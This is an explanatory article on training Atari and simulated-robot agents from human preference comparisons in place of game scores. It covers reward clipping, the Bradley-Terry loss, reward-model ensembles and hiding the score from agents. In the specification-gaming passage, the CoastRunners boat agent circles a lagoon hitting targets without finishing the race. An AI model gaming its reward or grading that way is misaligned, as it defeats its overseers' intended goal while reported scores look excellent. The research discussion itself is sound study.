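# Replacing the Atari game score with rewards learned from human preferences and demonstrations

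## Game score as a reward, and the case for replacing it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In a video game the reward can be the score, and for a simulated robot it is usually a formula that a programmer has written. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the score or the formula. Instead, people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a neural network fitted to those choices supplied the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of these experiments. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings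 of people playing. Both teams used the real score only to grade the agents.

An Atari score is exact and readily available. The case for replacing it is that most tasks have no score, and even where there is one, it can reward the wrong behaviour.

### Learning to play from the score

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player steers through a maze, eats pellets and avoids ghosts, except during short spells when the ghosts are edible and worth a lot of points. At each step the agent gets an observation, the picture on the screen. A single frame doesn't show which way a ghost is moving, so agents usually get the last few frames together. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a network to play several Atari games from the raw screen, using four frames, each cropped and shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The agent responds with an action, which is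 one of 4 to 18 joystick moves, depending on the game.

After each action, the emulator, a program that imitates the console, returns the next picture and a reward. The reward is the change in the score, which is usually zero. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one game, from the start until the player runs out of lives. The policy turns observations into actions. In this work it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the return, without giving the agent the rules of the game.

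Delay makes this hard. A reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, and the agent has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit. During training most agents therefore count near rewards more heavily than distant ones. They maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99 and fifteen decisions a second, both common settings for Atari, a reward ten seconds away counts for a little over a fifth of its face value.

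A few learning algorithms recur in the experiments. DQN (deep Q-network), developed by Mnih and colleagues, estimates the future return of every possible action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and the closely related A3C adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turns out better than expected from a separate estimate of return, called the critic. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) also adjusts the policy directly, but limits how much each update can change it.

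### How the score became the standard, and how researchers edited it

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced a platform that gives an agent access to hundreds of Atari 2600 games. The reward is the change in score, so a researcher can apply an agent to a new game without writing any code specific to that game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) adds that the games are varied enough to require general competence, that people find them challenging, and that an independent party designed them, so experimenters could not have tailored them to an algorithm. By 2017 hundreds of papers had used the platform, and the most common measure of success was the score over an episode.

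The score is still a handcrafted reward, written by a programmer who was making a game. The agents in most of these papers did not train on the unmodified score.

Atari games score on very different scales. Eating a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can earn 1,600 points, while each reward in *Pong* is between −1 and 1. Large rewards produce large updates to the network, so a learning rate that works for one game can ruin training in another. Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same settings for every game, so during training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, a method called reward clipping. They still used the real score for evaluation, and noted that clipping kept the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

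van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, measured both sides of the bargain on 57 games. With raw rewards the typical size of the updates varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude; with clipping, by just under four. On the other side, a clipped agent maximises how often rewards come rather than their sum. In *Ms. Pac-Man* it valued ghosts no more than pellets. When van Hasselt and colleagues dropped clipping and rescaled the learning targets instead, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

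*Time Pilot*, a shooting game, went the other way. The agent with unclipped rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly and move on to the next level, which looks like good play. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and ended up with more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues put this down partly to the discount factor, which left both agents short-sighted. Over all 57 games the unclipped agent did at least as well on 32, and the median difference was only 0.4 percent in its favour. So a fairly crude distortion of the reward did little harm on average, and on some games it helped. (Later agents have mostly moved on: *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how compression of the learning targets became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards.)

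*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that many agents optimise a handcrafted proxy for the objective they are evaluated on, and lists reward clipping and discounting as examples. This matters for any comparison between a learned reward and "the score", because the conventional agent was already learning from a proxy.

### Formulas for simulated robots

A simulated robot comes with no score at all, so somebody has to write one. The usual test bodies live in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the usual goal is to move forward. One of the simplest is the hopper, a single leg with a torso and three motorised joints. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, gave it this reward at each step:

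r = vₓ − 0.005‖a‖² + 1

Here vₓ is forward speed, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared forces that the agent applies at the joints, so violent movement reduces the reward. The final 1 is a bonus for not having fallen over; a fall ends the episode. The hopper reward in OpenAI's Gym, the toolkit that Christiano and colleagues used, has the same three parts, though the weights may differ. Gymnasium, a later version of the toolkit, lists a default penalty weight of 0.001 in its current documentation.

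Each reward term is meant to prevent something a robot might otherwise learn to do. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) explains that without the constant bonus, an agent facing mostly penalties might do best by ending the episode as fast as possible. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) also penalised hard impacts, to encourage smooth gaits rather than hopping.

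Because of the bonus, a hopper that merely balances still collects close to 1 at every step. Duan and colleagues observed that robots early in training can get stuck standing at the starting point or diving slowly forward. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested different bonus sizes on a two-legged walker in another simulator and found that the default value of 1 worked far better than 0 or 5. With a bonus of 0, the agent had too much difficulty discovering even a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced without ever taking a step.

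That 1 would be hard to derive from the idea of walking. Someone chose it, and other people choose different values, even for what is supposed to be the same task. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the coefficients for a running humanoid in two sets of simulated tasks. The MuJoCo version gives 5 for staying alive and weights speed at 0.25, while the Roboschool version gives 2 for staying alive and weights speed at 1. Such formulas work well enough to have stayed in use, and *WestWorld* (2026), on models that predict robot motion, still uses the standard hopper reward.

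### The boat that did not finish the race

A bad coefficient causes a visible failure, because the robot stands still, but a score can fail as a reward even while the numbers look excellent. The best-known case is in OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published on 21 December 2016.

The game was *CoastRunners*, a boat race in which most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, however, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would measure racing performance well enough, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

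The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race. A table of benchmark scores would have made it look like a superhuman racer.

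This is an anecdote about one game, and the post does not estimate how common such cases are. But Machado and colleagues describe the same pattern on the Atari platform, where in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that whether the boat's behavior is a problem depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the aim is to test a learning algorithm, the boat is a success, because the algorithm found more reward than anyone expected. If the aim is to get a boat around a course, the agent is useless, and a better algorithm may only make it worse, since it will find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate steps to make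 a task easier to learn, whereas in OpenAI's account the points were the game's own score. By that account, OpenAI adopted an existing reward without checking that it measured what they thought it did, rather than writing a bad one themselves.

### Teaching by example and teaching by judgment

A programmer could fix *CoastRunners* by rewarding progress around the course. It is much less clear how to write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the examples Christiano and colleagues use, because the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensors. The same goes for a backflip. By 2017 there were two established ways of getting the goal from a person instead, and the OpenAI post recommended exploring both.

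One alternative to the game score is to learn from demonstrations. In imitation learning, the agent copies recordings of a person doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains an agent on that reward. Either method would probably have kept the boat on the course, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race.

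Both methods need someone who can do the task. A person can play Atari with a joystick, but it is hard to see how anyone would demonstrate good hopping by setting the forces at three joints many times a second. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example of where demonstrations stop being practical, robots with many joints and very non-human bodies. Ibarz and colleagues add that an agent trained purely to imitate cannot perform much better than the person it imitates. Judging a task is easier than doing it, and many people who can't do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one.

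The other way is to have a person watch the agent and judge it. The simplest version uses the person's ratings directly as the reward, but this takes a lot of the person's time. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained each of their agents for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play at sixty frames a second. Someone rating all of it for forty hours a week would need 23 weeks for one game.

Earlier researchers had already seen that a model of a person's judgments could stand in for the person. Christiano and colleagues review this work and focus on its limits, since they were claiming to go beyond it. TAMER, a framework that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learned a reward function from a human trainer, but in much simpler settings, where an agent can learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly. Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012) asked for comparisons between stretches of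 behaviour, much as the Atari experiments later did. However, their method assumed that the reward measured the distance to an unknown target policy, and that this policy was a linear function of hand-coded features, which are quantities that a programmer has chosen in advance as relevant. In their experiments, a program that followed the same assumptions gave the answers instead of people, so it is unclear whether the method would work with real annotators.

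Riad Akrour and colleagues (2012 and 2014) came closest, fitting a reward to preferences and then optimising it, the same basic approach that Christiano and colleagues took. But they too relied on hand-coded features, and their tasks were small: continuous problems with four degrees of freedom, and small discrete ones. A programmer who writes such features has already done part of the work of designing the reward, by deciding what it can depend on, and nobody had a set of these features for the Atari screen.

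Akrour and colleagues also asked people to compare whole trajectories, which takes time. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds. They estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, using less than ten times as much human time.

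## How comparisons of short clips become a reward

An annotator who picks the better of two clips gives one judgment about a few seconds of play, but an agent learning an Atari game needs a reward fifteen times a second. Christiano and colleagues therefore used the annotator's choices to train a second neural network, the reward model, which predicts a reward for every step.

### Three processes at once

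The 2017 method runs three processes at the same time, which pass data round in a circle.

Training uses three processes. In the first, the agent plays, the reward model assigns a reward to every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (A2C for Atari, TRPO for the simulated robots) adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The second process takes recordings of this play and shows pairs of clips to an annotator, who can answer that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two are tied, or it is impossible to tell. The program discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest as labels. The third process refits the reward model to the stored labels and sends the new weights to the first.

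The processes run asynchronously. An Atari run of 50 million steps took about a day, and contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so the agent played roughly 2,000 steps while a person compared one pair of clips. In a run with 5,500 labels, contractors saw at most 275,000 steps of play, about half a percent of the total, and the reward model had to generalise to the rest.

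The reward changes while the agent is learning from it, so the same screen may earn more or less an hour later. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred algorithms that adjust the policy directly, which earlier work had used successfully with changing rewards. They kept the standard settings except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. They adjusted this bonus because TRPO limits each update, which can leave the agent exploring too little when the reward changes.

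### Why comparisons, and why clips

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the robots and for behaviour that has no score, such as a backflip. An annotator who marks each clip out of ten has to keep to the same standard for hours while the agent improves, but one who compares two clips only has to judge them against each other.

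Comparisons also help when rewards vary widely in size, because the network doesn't have to predict the sizes. On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on exact totals from a program. Neither method was consistently better on Atari, where rewards were clipped.

Even very short clips took people a while to understand. Beyond a certain length, the time people needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest length in that range, and used 25 steps for Atari, or about 1.7 seconds, and 1.5 seconds for the robots, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task.

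Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. However, people's time was the scarce resource, and they compared short clips almost as fast as single frames. Christiano and colleagues tested single frames only on the robot tasks, where they would have needed significantly more comparisons of frames than of clips to get the same results. Clips also reduce the number of ties. In a game where points are rare, two random moments usually both earn no points. Two clips often both earn none either, but ties never made up a large majority of the data.

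The drawback of using clips is that a label does not show which moment led the person to prefer one clip over the other. The reward model has to learn this from many labels.

### The Atari reward model

The reward model for Atari takes the same input as the policy, a stack of the last four frames. The frames pass through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture so that a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Each layer has 16 filters, measuring 7 by 7 pixels in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second and 3 by 3 in the last two. A layer of 64 units follows, and then a single number, the predicted reward for that step. For the robots, which supply measurements instead of pictures, a simpler network with two layers of 64 units was enough.

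The Atari reward model sees only four frames at a time, about a quarter of a second of play, which limits what it can reward. It can learn that an exploding enemy ship is good, but it cannot make the reward for opening a door depend on what the player did a minute earlier unless that action left a trace on the screen. Christiano and colleagues point out that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, could in principle base the reward on the whole history.

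The program evaluates a clip by running the network on each of its 25 steps and adding up the outputs, without discounting later steps. Christiano and colleagues interpret this as assuming that the annotator doesn't care when in the clip something happens, and they note that discounting would also have been reasonable.

### From two sums to a probability

The training data contain choices but no rewards, so the method needs a rule for turning predicted rewards into predicted choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Chess uses Elo ratings similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. Here, clips take the place of players, and a clip's rating is the sum of its predicted rewards.

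If S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two clips, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first is

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁))

The second form shows that P depends only on the difference between the sums. If they are equal, P is 0.5. If they are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and P is 0.731.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit what actually happened:

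loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)]

The sum runs over the labels. The weights μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the annotator preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 if they preferred the second, and one half each for a tie. If the predicted rewards sum to 1.2 for the first clip and 0.2 for the second, a label for the first clip adds −log 0.731 = 0.313 to the loss, and a label for the second adds −log 0.269 = 1.313. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two sums are equal, so ties train the model to predict similar sums for both clips.

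If the annotator chose the first clip, each training step pushes S₁ up and S₂ down with a force of 1 − P, which here is 0.269. If the annotator had chosen the second clip, the push would have gone the other way with a force of 0.731, because the predicted probability of that choice was lower. Within a clip, the push applies equally to all 25 outputs, including those for steps in which nothing happened. But uneventful steps appear in losing clips about as often as in winning ones, so over many labels the pushes on them roughly cancel. Something that appears mostly in winning clips, such as an exploding enemy, ends up with a higher reward.

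Real annotators sometimes press the wrong key, even when the choice is obvious. The Bradley-Terry formula leaves almost no room for this. If the sums differ by 10, it puts the chance of the opposite choice at about 1 in 22,000, and a single slip would then produce an enormous loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that an annotator answers at random 10 percent of the time. Ibarz and colleagues, who kept the assumption, write it as

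P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

where the 0.05 is there because half of the random answers fall on each clip. In the example, the probability drops from 0.731 to 0.708. The correction hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal when the sums are far apart:

| Difference between sums | Label | Probability of that label, plain | With 10% random answers | Loss, plain | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
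| 1 | for the higher sum | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| 1 | for the lower sum | 0.269 | 0.292 | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| 10 | for the higher sum | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 0.00005 | 0.051 |
| 10 | for the lower sum | 0.00005 | 0.050 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

In the last row the loss falls from 10 to 3, and it can never go much higher, however far apart the sums are. The label's push on the sums shrinks even more, from almost 1 to about 0.0008, so one mistaken label can no longer pull the reward model away from what hundreds of other labels support.

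The drawback of this correction is that the formula treats a wrong label and a confidently wrong reward model the same way. If the model rates a bad clip 10 points above a good one, a correct label on that pair will barely change the model. Labels on other pairs, whose sums are closer together, have to fix the error.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding a constant c to every step's reward raises the sum for each 25-step clip by 25c, so the difference between two clips stays the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore contain no information about where zero is. A reward model that gives −3 for standing still and −2 for scoring fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives 0 and 1.

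The size of rewards is also hard to infer from comparisons. An annotator who prefers 10 points to 1 gives the same label as one who prefers 100 points to 1. In theory, the rate of mistakes could reveal the difference. If people chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, they would pick a reward of 1 over nothing 73 percent of the time and a reward of 2 over nothing 88 percent of the time, and enough labels would distinguish the two. But this works only for small differences. With 10 against 1, they would choose wrongly about once in 8,000 comparisons, and with 100 against 1, almost never. No Atari run had enough labels to detect that, and the synthetic oracle, a program that replaced the human annotator in many experiments, always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

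If annotators never make mistakes, even unlimited labels may not be enough to identify the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is better on average than the safe action if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. In both cases, a perfectly reliable annotator prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the labels are identical even though the best policy is different.

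Ibarz and colleagues remark that the reward model can learn how far apart two rewards are only if its training comparisons happen to include pairs of clips linked by intermediate rewards. For example, a clip worth 50 links a clip worth 100 to one worth 10 if it loses to the first and beats the second. Few such clips exist in a game where rewards are either tiny or huge.

The labels do not fix the reward's zero point and give little information about its scale, so Christiano and colleagues set both by hand. They shifted the reward model's output to a mean of zero and rescaled it to a standard deviation of 0.05 for Atari and 1 for the robots. The agent's learning rate and entropy bonus suit rewards of a certain size, as the trouble with raw Atari scores had shown. Normalising let Christiano and colleagues use the same settings as for the real score instead of adjusting them. Ibarz and colleagues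 found 0.05 by trial and error and report that it was important for stable training.

Moving the reward's zero point is harmless if the agent cannot affect how long an episode lasts, because every policy then gains or loses the same amount. But it can change which policy is best when episodes can end early. For example, an agent might receive a reward of −1 for every step until it finds the exit of a maze. From five steps away, walking straight out gives −5, while wandering for twenty steps gives −20. Adding 2 to every reward changes these totals to +5 and +20. The agent should now stay in the maze for as long as possible, even though every comparison between clips of equal length would come out the same as before.

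Knox and colleagues point this out with a similar task, and in their grid-world experiments the standard method failed catastrophically unless they corrected for it. Normalising the reward to a mean of zero would not help, because zero would then stand for average play, and an agent in a worse than average position would gain by getting itself killed. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agents, though their stated reason was that an episode's end gives away information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing zero point helps explain why fixed-length episodes became common in this field.

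### Making do with a few thousand labels

The Atari reward model trains on one label for every ten steps the agent takes. Over 50 million steps, it trains on a label 5 million times, so with 5,500 labels it uses each one about 900 times on average. A network can easily memorise a data set of that size, including the labelling mistakes, without learning anything that carries over to new clips.

As a precaution, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models instead of one and gave the agent their average output as its reward. Each model learned from its own bootstrap sample of the labels, which was as large as the full set but drawn with replacement, so some labels appeared several times and others not at all. Because the models learned from slightly different data, they made different mistakes. The program normalised each model's outputs separately before averaging, since otherwise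 the model with the largest outputs would have dominated.

For each model they also held back about 37 percent of the data as a validation set, to test it on labels it had not trained on. The result controlled the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising. The program increased the penalty if the validation loss rose above 1.5 times the training loss, and relaxed it if the validation loss fell below 1.1 times the training loss. In the second case, the model was probably not fitting its training data closely enough. The Atari models also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

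Christiano and colleagues also used the three models to choose which clips to show. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed from the agent's latest play, had each model predict the annotator's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models predict that the first clip will win with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, at least two of them must be badly off, and a label will help show which. If all three predict 0.5, the clips are about equally good according to every model, and a label is less informative. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so a single model could not have distinguished them.

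Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree is sensible, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. They write that one would ideally choose pairs by how much the answer is expected to improve the result. The models may disagree most about unusual clips that provide little information about normal play. Ibarz and colleagues went back to choosing clips at random and using a single reward model after finding that the ensemble didn't improve results and slowed down training.

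The timing of the labels matters too. An untrained reward model gives out meaningless rewards, and an agent that trains on them could pick up a bad policy for good. So on Atari, Christiano and colleagues first collected 500 labels on clips from an agent with random weights, and trained the reward model on them for 200 passes before the agent started to learn. For the robots, a quarter of all labels came from this initial phase. After that, labels arrived at a falling rate, roughly proportional on Atari to

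5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate is down to half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. The agent needs a good reward early on, but it also keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip contained, so labelling never stops altogether. With people this was only approximate, since contractors worked at uneven rates.

The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels. If it had used them all, the new labels, which show how the agent currently plays, would have been a small fraction of the total late in training and had little influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the model no longer trained on the first 2,500, including all 500 from the random agent. The final reward model was therefore fitted mainly to the behaviour of a fairly competent agent, and was probably less reliable on very bad play. Ibarz and colleagues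 instead kept every label.

### Do people add up reward?

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews a large body of statistical work showing that fitting a Bradley-Terry model recovers the true values if the choices follow that model. In the Atari method, this condition requires people to judge a clip by its total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people don't judge clips this way.

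One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds toward the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second, since they can see where each car is going.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If luck plays no part in what happens, this is

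regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the best return that an agent could still obtain from that point. In the maze where each step costs 1, two steps towards the exit and two steps away from it both add up to −2, so the standard model predicts a coin toss. But the regret is 0 for the steps towards the exit and 4 for the steps away, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them.

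In a test of this, 50 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk made 1,812 comparisons after learning a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid and all rewards are in dollars. Guessing would give a mean loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model got 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to giving the person's actual choice an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.54 and 0.57. Both models did better than guessing but predicted individual answers poorly. The practical difference between them was also modest. With fewer than a hundred or so labels, rewards learned from regret led to near-optimal policies more often, but with about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies.

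*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper, explains why the wrong assumption may do so little damage. If people choose between clips by regret, but a program fits their choices as though they had added up reward, the network learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available. An agent that maximises this quantity instead of the reward still ends up with the right policy, provided that the best action in every situation gets exactly zero. It may even learn faster, because each action's immediate reward already includes the action's consequences.

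The condition is strict, and it brings back the problem of the missing zero point. If the learned values are slightly too high, an agent can collect reward forever by looping, and if they are too low, it will try to end the episode. Knox and colleagues got the values closer to zero by including clips that run past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for every step after it. They warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains. A constant error of this kind would not have mattered for the Atari agents, because they never saw an episode end.

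It is hard to say how far the criticism applies to the 2017 experiments. The synthetic oracle labelled clips by their summed true reward, so it met the assumption by construction, and its results are not evidence about people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rejects this way of simulating annotators because the labels do not match human judgments, and compares whole trajectories instead. The human contractors' instructions pushed them towards the assumption. They were to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there, for example whether it had more lives left. This mattered because two clips almost never start from the same situation. It is unclear whether people can follow such an instruction when a crash is obviously coming.

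Later evidence agrees with the van experiment but is limited. In a test with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) displayed each clip's total reward above the animation to help with close calls. In one example pair, the clip with the higher total looked clumsy or indirect. The paper reports that most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total in such cases.

Regret is also a problematic model because, according to *SP3O* (2026), annotators can judge by it only if they know how the environment works and what the best play would have been. A contractor who has tried the game for five minutes may well not know either. *SP3O* proposes a model in between, in which people watch a clip and predict what will probably happen next. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a related model, in which a clip's value is its summed reward plus the reward expected after it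 ends. Summed reward is still the most common choice, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), partly because it is simple and partly because so much research already builds on it.

All of these alternatives still place every clip on a single scale. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which is about language models, lists two ways human choices can fail to fit such a scale. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance because a different feature stands out in each pair, and no set of numbers can reproduce that cycle. Annotators may also want different things. If half like a cautious style of play and half a bold one, the best-fitting reward model gives both styles the same reward, as it would if everyone had called them a tie.

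## Hiding the score from the agent and grading the agent by it

An Atari game displays its score on screen, so an agent can see its reward even if it isn't given the score separately. A reward model could learn to respond to changes in the digits without learning anything about enemy ships. Christiano and colleagues therefore covered the score area with a constant black background in all seven of their games. They also blanked the count of enemy ships in *BeamRider*, a shooting game, and the speedometer in *Enduro*, a car race. According to Ibarz and colleagues, points in *Enduro* accumulate in proportion to the car's speed, so the speedometer nearly displays the reward. Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score too, but a slight mismatch between the blanking in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames ruined some of their runs.

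Later work suggests the precaution was necessary. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models with the score left on the screen, then blurred one region of the picture at a time to see how much the predictions changed. The score display mattered most in *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. The ball mattered most in *Breakout*, where a paddle keeps it bouncing against a wall of bricks. The results differed because *Seaquest* updates the displayed score at once, while *Breakout* updates it one step after the reward, too late to help predict it. Removing the display made the *Seaquest* predictions much noisier and left the *Breakout* predictions unchanged. These models learned from exact rewards rather than comparisons, so it is unclear how much a visible score would have helped in 2017.

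### What the end of an episode gives away

Learning algorithms assume that no reward comes after an episode ends. Suppose an agent playing *Breakout* expects a discounted return of 5. Missing the ball reduces that to 0 if it ends the episode, but may reduce it only to 4.8 if play continues with the next ball. Nearly all Atari rewards are positive, so a return of 0 is about the worst possible outcome, and the agent learns to avoid it.

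Many researchers deliberately end an episode as soon as the player loses a life. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a toolkit for such experiments, describes both this convention and the alternative of ending the episode only when the game is over. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, trained DQN agents both ways. In *Breakout*, the agent whose episodes ended with each life improved much faster, though the other reached similar scores about halfway through training. In *Seaquest*, the same kind of agent did significantly better throughout. Roderick and colleagues write that ending episodes at the loss of a life in effect informs the agent that it should avoid losing a life at all costs.

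In some games, an agent can score well by learning from little more than when the game ends. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 for death is sufficient for a high score in *Breakout*, because longer games bring more points. A reward model that had learned nothing, but gave a small positive reward at every step, could therefore look like a success. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, warns of such spuriously high scores. The documentation of imitation, a software library for this kind of research, points out that each ending has to be designed by hand. Since an ending typically marks success or failure, it acts as a small handcrafted reward.

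Both teams therefore hid from the agent when it lost a life or a game ended. The emulator still restarted after each game, but the agent's episode never ended, and the picture sometimes jumped back to the start. In the robot tasks, Gym ends an episode when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues instead let the episode continue and added a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn about.

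The 2017 paper's list of standard Atari settings still includes ending an episode when the agent loses a life, which does not fit with the rest of the paper. This setting may have applied only to the agents trained on the real score, which would have given them a hint that the others lacked. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared agents with and without life information on three games and concluded that results obtained with that information are invalid for comparison.

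### A penalty in place of death

When the end of a game is hidden from the agent, dying carries little penalty in most games, because the score doesn't fall and a new game begins at once. Both teams therefore had the synthetic oracle count the end of a game as a penalty when it supplied the labels, and the agent had to learn this penalty from comparisons, like everything else. The exception was *Pong*, where the agent already loses a point for each missed ball and a game also ends when the agent wins.

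Contractors received similar guidance in words. For *BeamRider*, they were told that shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was "very bad". They were to rate a clip as definitely bad if it might contain even one frame of the agent dying, but as average play if it began after the death.

The oracle's labels thus reflected the score minus a penalty for the end of a game, while the experimenters graded the agent on the score alone. The size of that penalty mattered in *Seaquest*, where the player's submarine must surface regularly, both to get air and to earn points for rescued divers. Ibarz and colleagues' agents never learned to surface in any version of the experiment. Surfacing takes time away from shooting, and the penalty was small, so an agent gained more by staying down and shooting until it died. Ibarz and colleagues also attribute the failure to the comparisons, which did not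 convey how much more it is worth to collect all the divers and bring them up than to shoot enemies.

With demonstrations and a full set of labels, the agent averaged about 500 points. DQfD, a version of DQN that also learns from demonstrations, averaged 12,400 when it trained on the true reward, and the person who recorded the demonstrations averaged 74,374. The whole gap shouldn't be attributed to the learned reward, because the agent with the true reward probably also had a signal for when the game ended. *Observe and Look Further* (2018), which follows the DQfD experiments in this respect, ends training episodes when the game is over. A better reward model might not have helped much, because with such a small penalty, staying underwater may have been the correct solution to the task the agent was given.

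### The synthetic oracle

Most of the 2018 experiments, and all the 2017 tests that removed one component of the method at a time, relied on the synthetic oracle, which picks the clip with the higher true reward. Querying a program uses almost no resources, so both teams could repeat oracle runs several times, but they had only one run per game and set-up with human labels.

The agent in an oracle run never receives the score directly, but the score determines every label. Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the true reward "indirectly available". But the labels convey little of it. All 6,800 labels together cover at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.7 percent. Each label favours one clip, the other or neither, so it carries at most 1.58 bits. The whole run therefore provides at most about 10,800 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes. An agent that trains on the clipped score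 gets one of three values at each of its 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would show DQfD the reward in only 1 percent of its steps. They say DQfD would then perform very poorly, but they do not report the results.

The oracle's labels are also much cleaner than a person's. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, argues that experiments with synthetic feedback miss much of what happens with real annotators. People get tired or distracted, misunderstand the task, answer late, and contradict each other and themselves. The paper still supports synthetic feedback as a core part of evaluation, because it allows cheap and consistent comparisons between methods, but argues that it is not sufficient on its own.

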